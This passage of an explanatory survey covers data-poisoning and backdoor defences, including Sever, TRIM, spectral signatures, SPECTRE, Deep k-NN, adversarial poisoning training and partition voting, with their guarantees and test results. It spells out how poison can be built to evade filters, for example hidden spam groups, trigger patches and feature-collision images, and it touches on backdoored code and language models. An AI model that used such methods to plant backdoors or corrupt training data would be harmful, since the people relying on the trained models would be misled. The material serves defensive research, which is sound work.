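The first round of removal produces a somewhat better model, which is then better at identifying wrong labels in the next round. On CIFAR-10, with 30% of the labels wrong in the same way, the method raised accuracy from 73% to 87%. These were labelling errors, not an attack, although consistent errors are harder to deal with than random ones.

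Shen and Sanghavi also tested a backdoor attack by adding a small mark to some training images and giving them all the same wrong label. After ordinary training, the network gave marked test images the attacker's label at least 96% of the time. With iterative trimmed loss, that rate fell to about 1% or less, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The defence performed poorly without early stopping.

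In most of these tests, the researchers kept a share of the data five percentage points below the true share of clean examples. They report that the method isn't very sensitive to this choice, though deleting too much can do more harm than the bad data does. When only 10% of the MNIST labels were wrong, accuracy was 92.4% with no defence, 92.7% with the usual setting, and 90.6% when they kept 15 points less than the true clean share. Their mathematical analysis covers examples with wrong outputs but correct features, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who also chooses the features.

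### What each score can detect

An attacker who controls the features can make poison that fits the model better than the genuine data does. In an invented example, a company predicts house prices from size alone, using a single price per square metre. It has records of ten genuine sales, and an attacker adds two fake ones.

| | Each genuine sale | Each fake sale |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 m² | 1,000 m² |
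| Recorded price | €300,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Predicted price | €109,524 | €1,095,238 |
| Prediction error | €190,476 | €95,238 |
| Sever score, relative to a genuine sale | 1 | 25 |

The true price is €3,000 per square metre, but a model trained on all twelve sales estimates €1,095. The fake houses are so large that a small change in the price per square metre changes their predicted prices considerably, so the model fits them more closely than the genuine sales. A defence that drops the two worst-fitting points will therefore drop two genuine sales. Sever multiplies each error by the size of the house, which gives the fake sales gradients five times as large as those of the genuine sales, and scores 25 times as high. It deletes both fake sales, and a model trained on the remaining sales gives the correct price.

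TRIM could still succeed here if its first random selection happened to be the ten genuine sales, because the model would fit them perfectly and the two fakes would have enormous errors. But there are 66 ways to choose ten sales out of twelve, and every other choice includes at least one fake, which is enough to pull the model towards both. TRIM then stops at the wrong answer. The correct answer has a lower loss, but TRIM doesn't reach it, so the proof about the best possible choice is of little use for predicting what TRIM does here.

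An L2 filter would catch a house ten times as large as the rest. But in many dimensions, a point can be extreme in one direction without being unusually far from the centre, as the example with 10,000 measurements shows. Similarly, if a defender ranked examples by the length of their gradients, poison with moderately large gradients in one direction could go undetected among genuine examples whose gradients point in thousands of different directions. Sever instead measures gradients only along the direction in which they vary most.

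This also limits what Sever can detect. Its score works best when the genuine gradients vary by similar, small amounts in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often varies much more in a few directions. If the genuine data varies more in one of these directions than the poison does in its own, v points along that direction and Sever may delete unusual but genuine examples. Sever can also miss an attack that needs only a small change to the model, because the poison's gradients can then be small.

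### Sever against the simpler filters

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on regression and classification, using one artificial and one real dataset for each. They compared it with training on all the data, with RANSAC, and with four filters that delete the points with the highest score. The filters scored points by L2 distance, loss, gradient length, or the gradient's distance from the average gradient. The last filter differs from Sever only in using the whole distance instead of the distance along v, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of looking for a shared direction.

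The researchers were generous to these baselines in some respects. They ran the filters for as many rounds as Sever and had them delete the same share of the data, instead of using a single pass. This made the loss filter similar to TRIM, except that deleted points could not return. RANSAC produces many candidate models and normally needs a rule for choosing among them. The researchers reported whichever had the lowest test error, which no real defender could do, but RANSAC still did badly. They reported results for the attack settings that did the most damage to Sever as well as those that worked best against the baselines. This is fairer than using only attacks that suit the new defence, but an attack designed around Sever's score would be a harder test than the worst of a set of existing attacks.

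The regression dataset came from drug design and had 3,084 training examples with 410 features each. The task was to predict a measure of protein activity. The researchers designed an attack that makes the model predict zero for every input. When all weights are zero, the genuine data pulls them by a total of Xᵀy, where X holds the features and y the true answers. The attacker cancels this pull by adding m nearly identical points with features Xᵀy/(αm) and the answer −β. If α and β are equal, the pulls cancel exactly and training ends with all weights at zero. By varying α and β separately, the researchers found versions of the attack that got past the baselines.

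Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42 when the poison equalled 10% of the clean data, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 without poison. It removed about a third of the damage that the best baseline left, a fairly modest advantage. Most baselines did worse than no defence when the attack was tuned against them, because they deleted mainly genuine points and so increased the poison's share of what remained. Sever outperformed the baselines only when the poison exceeded about 5.5%. With very little poison, every method had a lower error than training on the clean data, apparently because the original dataset already contained a few bad points.

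The classification tests used support vector machines and the clustered attacks from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. On artificial data with a clean error of 5.8%, the attack that worked best against the loss filter raised the filter's error above 30% with 1.5% poison, while Sever's error stayed close to the clean error. The attack that worked best against Sever raised its error to at most 9.05%.

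The researchers tried 96 settings of the attack on the real dataset, the Enron e-mails. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, while the baselines' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. The error without poison was 3%. No single attack defeated all the baselines at once, and some baselines did well against particular attacks. Sever held up against all the attacks, which would matter most to a defender who doesn't know which one to expect.

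These filters could also delete more than those in the 2018 tests, which removed only 5% of each class. Diakonikolas and colleagues set the quota high enough to remove all the poison even if it was all in the smaller class. With 3% poison, that means deleting roughly 10% of each class over two rounds. Even with a perfect ranking, the filter would then delete around 300 of the company's genuine e-mails. Setting the quota also requires knowing how much poison to expect.

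### Poison that other poison hides

With 3% poison on the Enron data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. This was still better than the baselines, but more than four times the clean error. Sever kept the error to 7% or less on 42 of the 48 attacks examined at this level. The other six did much more damage because some of the poison had a score close to zero in the first round.

A support vector machine gives a zero gradient to any example that it classifies correctly by a comfortable margin, and some of these examples can be poisoned. Suppose an attacker wants a spam filter to treat "invoice" as a sign of spam, and adds two groups of messages labelled as spam. Messages in the first group contain "invoice" together with many words typical of legitimate mail. The model fits these messages poorly, so they have large gradients and push the weight on "invoice" towards spam. Messages in the second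 group contain "invoice" and little else. The first group has already made "invoice" a sign of spam, so the model classifies the second group correctly by a comfortable margin, and its gradients are zero.

In the first round, Sever deletes the first group but cannot detect the second. When it retrains the model, the weight on "invoice" moves back towards legitimate mail, and the model no longer fits the second group well. Those messages now have large gradients. They begin to distort the model, but they also get high scores, so another round can remove them. If the defender stops too soon, the second group stays in the training data and damages the model. No score that relies on a single trained model's gradients could find both groups at once.

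Diakonikolas and colleagues' score histograms show this happening over three rounds. In the first, a few poisoned e-mails had extremely high scores while others did not. By the third, almost all the remaining poisoned e-mails stood out. The researchers then reran Sever on the six difficult attacks with three rounds instead of two, deleting less in each round to keep the total about the same. The error was at most 7.4% on all six.

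The improvement therefore came from retraining more often, not from deleting more data. But the researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, whereas a real defender would have to choose the number of rounds beforehand. The version they analysed has no fixed number of rounds and continues for as long as the gradients vary too much in some direction. The rerun also used the same six attacks, so it doesn't show how Sever would do against an attacker who expected three rounds and designed the poison to survive them.

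## Which attacks do the guarantees cover, and which fall outside them?

Sever did well against attacks built to beat simpler filters, and it also has a proven guarantee against every attacker who controls up to a given share of the data, even one who knows exactly how the defence works. But the guarantee limits only the damage to the model as a whole, so an attacker can still seriously harm its predictions on a few inputs.

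### The attacker in the theorem

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove their guarantee in the ε-contamination model. The attacker inspects all n examples drawn from the true distribution and replaces any εn of them with anything. The defender receives the altered dataset without knowing which examples have changed.

Peter Huber's older model, from 1964, gives the attacker less power. Each example comes from the genuine distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution of the attacker's choice with probability ε. The attacker must choose that distribution without seeing the genuine examples, and he can't remove any of them. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the ε-contamination model, in which the attacker can replace genuine examples, is strictly stronger than Huber's. Suppose the company's 10,000 e-mails include 100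 from customers who write in Portuguese. With an ε of 1%, an attacker in the stronger model can delete all 100 and substitute Portuguese messages marked as spam. If he can only add messages, the genuine ones stay in the data and counteract his.

A defence that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one. Sever's proof assumes the stronger attacker, but its experiments only added examples. The proof also doesn't limit the content or labels of the poison, so it covers clean-label and adaptive attacks.

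### What Sever's theorem promises

Let f_i(w) be the loss on example i when the model has weights w, and let f̄(w) be the average loss over the whole population of genuine examples. The theorem requires a set of at least (1 − ε)n examples whose gradients, at every w that training might reach, have variance at most σ² in every direction (Cov[∇f_i(w)] ≤ σ²I) and an average within σ√ε of the population's average gradient. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of f̄.

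A critical point is a place where the loss has no slope, such as the bottom of a valley. At a γ-approximate critical point, the loss may slope slightly, but no small step lowers it by more than γ per unit of distance.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ | the slope that remains because ordinary training stops slightly early |
| σ | a limit on the standard deviation of the genuine gradients in any direction |
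| ε | the share of the examples that the attacker controls |
| O(…) | at most a fixed multiple of the quantity in brackets |

The σ√ε term comes from the same calculation as for averages. If the variance is no more than about σ², the poison can't have moved the average gradient by much more than σ√ε, which is 0.1σ with 1% poison and 0.2σ with 4%.

The probability of 9/10 comes from Sever's random cut-off. On average, each round deletes at least as many poisoned examples as genuine ones. The total of poisoned examples still present and genuine ones deleted therefore starts at no more than εn and doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever exceeding 10εn. If it stays within that limit, Sever deletes at most 11εn examples. With 1% poison, the proof allows Sever to delete up to 11% of the data. The proof also requires two-thirds of the data to survive, which this limit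 ensures only when ε is below about 3%.

The theorem is still a large advance on simple filters because the error does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, naive outlier removal can tolerate a poison share of only about 1/√d. Ignoring constants, that is 10% with 100 features, 1% with 10,000 and 0.1% with a million. Sever's limit does not change as features are added, provided that σ stays the same.

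A critical point is not always a good model, but it is if the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upward like a single bowl. The height above the bottom of a bowl is at most the slope multiplied by the distance to the bottom. If the slope is at most 0.01 and the best weights are at most 10 away, the loss is at most 0.1 above its minimum. For Sever, this gives

f̄(w) − f̄(w*) = O((σ√ε + γ)r),

where w* is the best set of weights and r is the radius of the region that the weights may occupy. If the bowl also curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least ξ, the limit becomes O((σ²ε + γ²)/ξ), which shrinks faster as ε falls.

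Support vector machines and logistic regression have convex losses, but the general guarantee for them is weaker. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at most of order ε^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. A defender would have to cut that fraction to a sixteenth to halve the bound.

### Conditions that real data may not meet

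Although the error limit doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, the amount of data needed does. Gao and colleagues corrected a mistake in Sever's calculation of this amount and designed an algorithm that needs only about d/ε examples. They also proved that, under the same assumptions, no algorithm can need much less data or achieve an error much below σ√ε. For the Enron data with 3% poison, d/ε is about 170,000, roughly 40 times the number of training e-mails. Even allowing for the constant factors omitted from this estimate, the theorem does not explain Sever's experimental success on Enron.

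Gao and colleagues also argue that Sever's conditions can be too strict, because the same examples must be well behaved at every w. A genuine e-mail may have an ordinary gradient under one model and an extreme one under another. Sever's calculation also assumes a maximum steepness for the loss on any single example. Even data that follows a bell curve may have no such maximum, because very large values are rare but possible, and the calculation then requires infinitely many examples. Gao and colleagues' algorithm estimates the gradient robustly at each training step, so the well-behaved examples can differ from step to step. The gradients must still have limited variance, which may not be true of very heavy-tailed data.

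Another difficulty is that σ depends on the direction in which the genuine gradients vary most. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in all the others. The defender must then set σ to 10, so a variance of 100 doesn't look suspicious in any direction. With 1% poison, an attacker can move the average gradient by about 1 in one of the low-variance directions, ten times as far as if σ were 1.

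The defender may also not know ε, the corrupted share of the data. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, note that most robust estimators approach their best accuracy only when given a tight upper limit on ε, which real defenders don't have. They give a general way to convert such an estimator into one that does about as well without the limit. A wrong estimate of ε may matter little when estimating averages. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) reports that, with 20% corruption, most of the estimators tested performed almost identically at assumed levels from 1% to 46%, though one did worse when the assumed level was too low. This may not carry over to trained models, since TRIM was more sensitive to the assumed level in the regression tests described earlier.

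Neural networks have non-convex losses, so even when the conditions of Sever's theorem hold, the critical point it guarantees may be a useless model. For example, a model with two weights that predicts a·b·x will predict zero for every input when a and b are both zero. Changing either weight alone makes no difference, so the slope is zero and this is a critical point, even though changing both together can lower the loss.

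*Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that rules out points like this by estimating the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In some non-convex problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, every point that passes both checks is a best solution. Li and colleagues don't list deep networks among their examples. The method also needs about d²/ε examples, where d is the number of weights and ε is the fraction of the data that is poisoned, and they give evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the d² factor. A network with a million weights and 1% poison would need 100 trillion examples.

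### Harm that an average can hide

Even if every condition holds, the theorem limits only the average loss. If a group makes up 1% of the test data, misclassifying all of it raises the average error by at most one percentage point. For example, if mail about building work makes up 1% of the test data, a spam filter with 3% error could start blocking all of it and still have an overall error of at most 4%.

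In the Enron results, the added errors could all fall on a larger group. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error was 4.34 points above the clean error, enough to misclassify every message from a group making up about 4.5% of the mail. The attacks in that test aimed to raise overall error, so there is no reason to think this happened, but the average error alone cannot rule it out.

Targeted attacks are an extreme case, because misclassifying one bid among 100,000 messages barely changes the average. A backdoor can leave the average unchanged, because inputs with the trigger don't occur in the genuine population.

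Poison aimed at a small group is also hard for a filter to detect. To outweigh a group that makes up 1% of the training data, an attacker needs roughly 1% poison, with gradients about as large as the group's own. That poison adds about as much variance as the group itself does, and a defender who wants to keep unusual but genuine customers has to tolerate the group's variance.

### Sever and TRIM against subpopulation attacks

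Jagielski and colleagues tested an attack that exploits this gap. The attacker trains their own network on similar data, uses its last layer to sort that data into 100 clusters, and chooses one to attack. They then take examples from that cluster, give them all the same wrong label, and add them to the victim's training data.

They tested Sever and TRIM on a network that classifies faces as male or female, with 7,000 training images. They gave both defences the exact number of poisoned images and allowed up to five rounds of removal. The table shows how much the error rose on each of the four worst-hit groups when the attacker added two poisoned images for every genuine one in the group.

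| Group | No defence | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 points | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| Average | 33 | 12 | 18 |

On average, TRIM removed nearly two-thirds of the damage and Sever nearly half. But of the four groups, TRIM almost completely protected two and failed to protect one. With a quarter as much poison, both defences worked well on average but failed to help one group, whose error still rose by 12 or 13 points. A typical group has only about 60 test images, so differences of a few points mean little. On film reviews, TRIM did not reduce the damage to a smaller language model and reduced the damage to a larger one by only about 8%.

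Jagielski and colleagues fairly call these defences inconsistent, though they were still useful on average. The attacker only flipped labels and did not try to evade either defence, so an adaptive attacker might do better. Defences built for backdoors also performed poorly. In a test on faces, one found all the poison but deleted a quarter of the training set, and the damage fell only from 22 points to 19.

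TRIM can make an attack worse. In an artificial example with three groups of 20 points, Jagielski and colleagues added 30 mislabelled points to one group. The model learned the attacker's label for that group, so the genuine points there had larger errors and TRIM deleted them.

Some models also provably cannot avoid this problem. Suppose a model divides its inputs into k groups and gives each group the label that is more common among its training examples. If there are n training examples in total, the smallest group has at most n/k of them. The attacker copies these with the opposite label, so the group has equal numbers of each label. If the data contains 60 building tenders marked legitimate and 60 similar ones marked spam, there is no way to tell from the data which 60 are genuine, so no outlier score can identify them. With 1,000 examples and a smallest group that makes up 1% of the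 population, only 20 poisoned examples are enough more than 99% of the time.

This is consistent with Sever's theorem, because misclassifying an entire group that makes up 1% of the population adds at most one percentage point to the average error. The proof assumes that the model decides each group's label from that group alone. Nearest-neighbour models work this way, and there is some evidence that neural networks do too, but in the experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero, even when the poison outnumbered the genuine examples two to one. The proof also covers only automatic defences. A defender who tested the model on a varied set of carefully checked examples could notice a sudden drop in one group's accuracy, provided the set included that group.

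### Larger models and neural networks

Models with more adjustable weights may be easier to attack in this way. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same face network twice, once adjusting only the 8,000 weights in its last layer and once adjusting all 134 million. With as many poisoned images as genuine ones in each group, the average damage to the five worst-hit groups was 13 points when only the last layer was trained and 38.5 points when all the weights were. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more separate rules for separate groups. The larger model was also more accurate without poison, at 96% against 85%, so a defender who chose the smaller one for its extra safety would lose accuracy.

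*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to worry about model size. Hoang studied linear and logistic regression with defences that limit the influence of each gradient, either by clipping its length or by replacing the average with the geometric median. In high dimensions, random genuine gradients point in almost unrelated directions, so each contributes only about 1/√D of its length towards the right answer, where D is the number of parameters, while the attacker can make the poisoned gradients agree perfectly. Hoang proves that with H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D ≥ 169H²/P², the attacker can make any model a point where training stops. With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, this condition is met at about 1.7 million parameters.

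To attack the geometric median, the attacker draws ordinary-looking inputs and labels them as his chosen model would. At that model, all his examples have zero gradients, and if there are enough of them, they keep the median gradient at zero.

Hoang did not test Sever, and this poison would do little to it because Sever trains on the plain average of the gradients, and the 99% that are honest would still pull the model away from the attacker's choice. The theorem also assumes far more honest data than most projects have, over 150 billion examples for a model with 1.7 million parameters. It shows that training would stay at the attacker's model once there, but not that training would reach it. Hoang's experiments are smaller and used other robust averages, but they also showed that reducing the number of parameters can help a model under attack.

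*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes earlier indiscriminate attacks on neural networks as underwhelming. It cites a 2022 attack that used 3% poison and lowered accuracy by only 1.11% on handwritten digits and 5.54% on CIFAR-10. The paper improves on these attacks and derives a threshold, computable without training, that largely determines which bad models an attacker can reach by poisoning.

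*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) did much more damage by adapting attacks from distributed learning. In that setting, many computers send gradients to a shared model, and a malicious one can send any gradient. At each training step, the paper's attacker calculates a harmful gradient, then adjusts the pixels of some images until training on them produces a similar gradient. With 1% poison in each batch, this reduced a small CIFAR-10 network to random guessing in three out of four runs.

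That result used plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a common training method that rescales each update, the same network never collapsed, but it trained more slowly. In one test with 20% poison, the network reached its best accuracy after 34 passes through the data instead of 4, and that accuracy was 61% instead of 67%. The attack was also weaker when the poisoned images had to resemble real ones.

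Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now, because the attacker knows the model's current weights and supplies new images at every step. These abilities also put the attack outside the ε-contamination model, in which the attacker alters a fixed dataset once. With 1% poison in each batch, the full 50 passes would use about half as many different poisoned images as genuine ones.

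## What defends against targeted and backdoor poisoning?

Average error reveals little about targeted and backdoor attacks, so some defences search a neural network's internal calculations for traces of the poison. Others change training so that a little poison has less effect. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2023 and used small photographs.

### Spectral signatures

To label an image, a neural network turns it into a new list of numbers at each layer. The numbers in the later layers, called features, describe whatever helps the network tell the classes apart. A trigger that always comes with the same label is very useful for this, so a backdoored network should represent the trigger strongly. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used this to find poisoned images.

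Their attacker sees the training data and knows the network's design and training procedure, but the defender does the training. The attacker puts a small mark on some pictures of planes, say, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. The defence works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the data.
2. Take the training images with one label and record each one's internal features at a late layer.
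3. Score the features as Sever scores gradients: find the direction, v, in which they vary most, and square each image's distance from the average along v.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the most poison the defender expects.
5. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch.

Unlike this method, Sever compares all examples at once, whatever their labels. Tran and colleagues also tried a group of robust training methods, citing Sever among them, and found that they could not reliably detect backdoor poison. This is probably because a network with a backdoor fits the poisoned images well, which makes their gradients small, while the trigger still shows in the network's internal features. Handling one label at a time also helps, because the ordinary differences between planes and birds would otherwise hide the difference between real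 birds and marked planes.

Poison is easier to find when its average lies far from the genuine average. Suppose the poisoned and genuine features each have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and poison makes up a share ε of the class. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates nearly all the poison if the squared distance between the two averages is at least 6σ²/ε. This guarantee requires a distance of at least about 11σ with 5% poison and about 24σ with 1%. The method failed on raw pixels, where the two groups overlapped too much, but internal features separated them much better. In one test, adding marked cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value, a measure of the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest was 1,031.

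The main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The researchers added 250 or 500 marked images to one class. They called this 5% or 10% poison, although it is about 0.5% or 1% of the training set. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9%. One round of removal brought it to within about a percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. In the worst case, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but the success rate fell from 74% to 2%. The defence also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class.

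The defender needs no clean examples, only an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. But the algorithm as written deletes the same number of images from every class. With ten classes and a limit of 500, it deletes 750 images from each class, including the nine that contain no poison.

All the poison in these tests had a visible mark and a wrong label. In the attack from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images so that the network later responds to a patch that never appeared in training. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images, even though the researchers ran it only on the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images. At best, it found almost half.

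The spectral signature method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code. Every attack configuration tested had a 100% success rate on undefended models, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

### SPECTRE: making faint poison visible

Like Sever, spectral signatures works poorly when data varies much more in some directions than in others. Suppose genuine internal features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and an attacker adds 5% poison, shifted by 10 in the second direction. The variance in the second direction rises from 1 to 5.75, but the variance in the first is still 100, so the defence ranks images along the first direction instead of the one in which the poison is shifted.

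*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by rescaling the features until the genuine images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, the first direction now has a variance of 1 and the second still has 5.75, so the poison stands out. The defender can't use the ordinary covariance matrix for this, because it is computed from the poisoned images too, and rescaling with it would bring both variances to 1. SPECTRE instead estimates the average and covariance of the genuine images with the robust method from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. In one test, SPECTRE found 248 of 250 poisoned images, but only 105 when it used the ordinary covariance.

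A robust estimate of the covariance of d features needs about d²/ε² examples. The network had 4,096 features and there were only 5,000 images per class, so SPECTRE first keeps just the k directions in which the data varies most. It tries many values of k and picks the one that makes the suspected poison stand out most after whitening. The same calculation identifies the class under attack, and it was correct in every test where the attack succeeded more than 33% of the time.

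The final score is τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)), where h is an image's whitened features and Σ is the covariance of all the whitened features. When α is 0, the score measures squared distance from the centre, weighting all directions equally. As α grows, it approaches squared distance along the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 of them, scoring by distance in all directions equally missed 3, and the combined score missed none.

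The threat model is the same as for spectral signatures. The defender again needs an estimate of the amount of poison but no clean images. Hayase and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, and the table below gives the attack success rates. In the two-pixel attack, half the poisoned images carry one coloured pixel and half carry another, which spreads the poison over more directions. The attacker uses both pixels together at test time.

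| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Striped pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

When Hayase and colleagues tested spectral signatures with 125 poisoned images, the defence made the attack stronger by deleting genuine images and leaving the poison. It did much better in the original tests by Tran and colleagues, where at most one of 250 poisoned images survived when deer was the target class. Hayase and colleagues also used deer, but made their poison from pictures of trucks instead of horses and used different marks.

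SPECTRE has in turn done worse when other researchers tested it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) ran its published code on a smaller network with 1.5% of the whole training set poisoned. In one test with wrongly labelled poison, the undefended network correctly classified 20% of images with the trigger. SPECTRE left that figure unchanged, while spectral signatures raised it to 31%. Spectral signatures did better than SPECTRE in all three tests at this poisoning level, the reverse of the 2021 ranking. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic datasets that stand in for larger ones. It could find the poison in some datasets of house numbers, but its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another collection of photographs. SPECTRE's near-perfect scores in 2021 are therefore a poor guide to how it does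 elsewhere. Large comparisons of backdoor defences have examined this problem more widely.

### Deep k-NN: comparing each image with its neighbours

Targeted attacks have no trigger to look for. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker wants the network to call one particular plane a frog. He takes a picture of a frog, x_b, and alters it slightly until its internal features resemble those of the plane, x_t, by finding the image x that minimises

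‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²,

where φ gives an image's internal features. The first term pulls the poison towards the plane, and the second keeps it looking like a frog. Its label is correct as far as any human can see. But when the network learns to call this image a frog, it tends to call the plane one too.

The poisoned frogs end up surrounded by planes, which Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) exploited in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training image, their defence finds the k images with the most similar internal features and deletes the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, the poisoned frogs can't outnumber the genuine planes around them, so the defender needs only a rough upper limit on the amount of poison. But a large k can delete genuine images from small classes,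 because a class of 100 images can never have the most common label among 5,000 neighbours. Peri and colleagues suggest a separate procedure for unbalanced datasets.

They tested the defence on 16 feature-collision attacks with 50 poisoned images each, counting only attacks that worked on an undefended network.

| Defence | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
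| Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

Deep k-NN's advantage was smaller against convex-polytope attacks, which surround the target with several poisoned images. Deep k-NN and the distance filter both removed nearly all the poison, but Deep k-NN also discarded 4.3% of the clean images and the distance filter discarded 9.1%.

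In these tests, the researchers had already trained the network on clean data, and the attacker poisoned only the data for a final round of training. The defender's task is harder without a trustworthy network to supply the features. The attackers also did nothing to evade the filter, and their method produced exactly the pattern it checks for.

Peri and colleagues offered Deep k-NN as a baseline for testing future clean-label attacks. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) tested this filter against Bullseye Polytope, a stronger feature-collision attack from 2020. The researchers gave the filter the exact number of poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 100% with no defence.

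### Training against simulated poison

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* presents a defence that doesn't try to identify the poison. It adapts adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. The defender attacks his own model throughout training:

1. Split each batch of training images at random, with about three-quarters in the first group and the rest in the second.
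2. Pick a wrong label for the second group.
3. Alter the first group slightly, in a few quick steps, so that training on it would push the second group towards the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with the labels they had originally.

The network is thus trained to classify images correctly while someone is trying to poison it. Against a feature-collision attack, the trained network treated poisoned frogs near the plane in feature space as mislabelled planes, so it still classified the plane correctly.

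In this threat model, the attacker can make small changes to every pixel in some share of the training images. He knows the network's design, the training procedure and the defence, but not the random choices made during training. The defender needs no clean data and doesn't know the target, but must choose how large a change to defend against.

Where possible, the tests were adaptive, meaning that the attacker trained their own copy of the network with the same defence before designing the poison. Gradient matching makes the poison's training gradient point in the direction that would cause the network to misclassify the target, and MetaPoison simulates several steps of the victim's training. Poison Frogs is the original feature-collision attack. The table gives attack success rates over 20 trials, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

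| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | a new network | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | a new network | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | all layers of an existing network | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Poison Frogs | the last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | the last layer only | 56% | 25% | 3% |

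Adversarial training against gradient matching also protected the network from the other attacks, which is useful because a defender seldom knows which attack to expect. In the Bullseye Polytope test that retrained only the last layer, this defence lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and raised training time from 8 minutes to 40. Putting only half of each batch in the first group reduced accuracy less, but the attack then succeeded 70% of the time. Spectral signatures stopped every attack in that test without lowering accuracy. According to the paper, this set-up suits filters because many poisoned images gather around one target. When the victim trained a new network and faced gradient matching, filters gave much weaker protection than adversarial training.

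Defending against backdoors with a visible patch requires a different simulation. When the researchers put a small patch on 5% of the training images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a checkerboard and 80% with the Firefox logo. Training with patches of random noise reduced the checkerboard's success rate to 30%, but the logo's only to 66%. Training with patches cut from other photographs reduced both to about 26%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The defender therefore has to guess roughly what kind of trigger the attacker will use.

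Spectral signatures and Deep k-NN hardly helped in these patch tests, but the test conditions were unfavourable to them. The attack patched 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, all from a single class, so half of that class was poisoned. A filter that looks for a small unusual group can't be expected to work when that group is as large as the rest of the class.

### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee for each prediction. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote. A hash, which is a fixed calculation on an example's content, determines its part, so adding or deleting an example changes only one part and the model trained on it.

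Suppose the company splits its 10,000 e-mails among 50 spam filters. A rival's bid arrives, and 35 filters call it legitimate while 15 call it spam. If the contractor adds nine poisoned messages, he can change at most nine votes, so "legitimate" still wins by at least 26 to 24. A tenth message could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide. In general, the winner cannot change if the total number of messages added and deleted is at most half its lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, it gets one extra vote before the lead is calculated.

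Altering an existing message counts as two changes because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore guarantees safety against only four altered messages.

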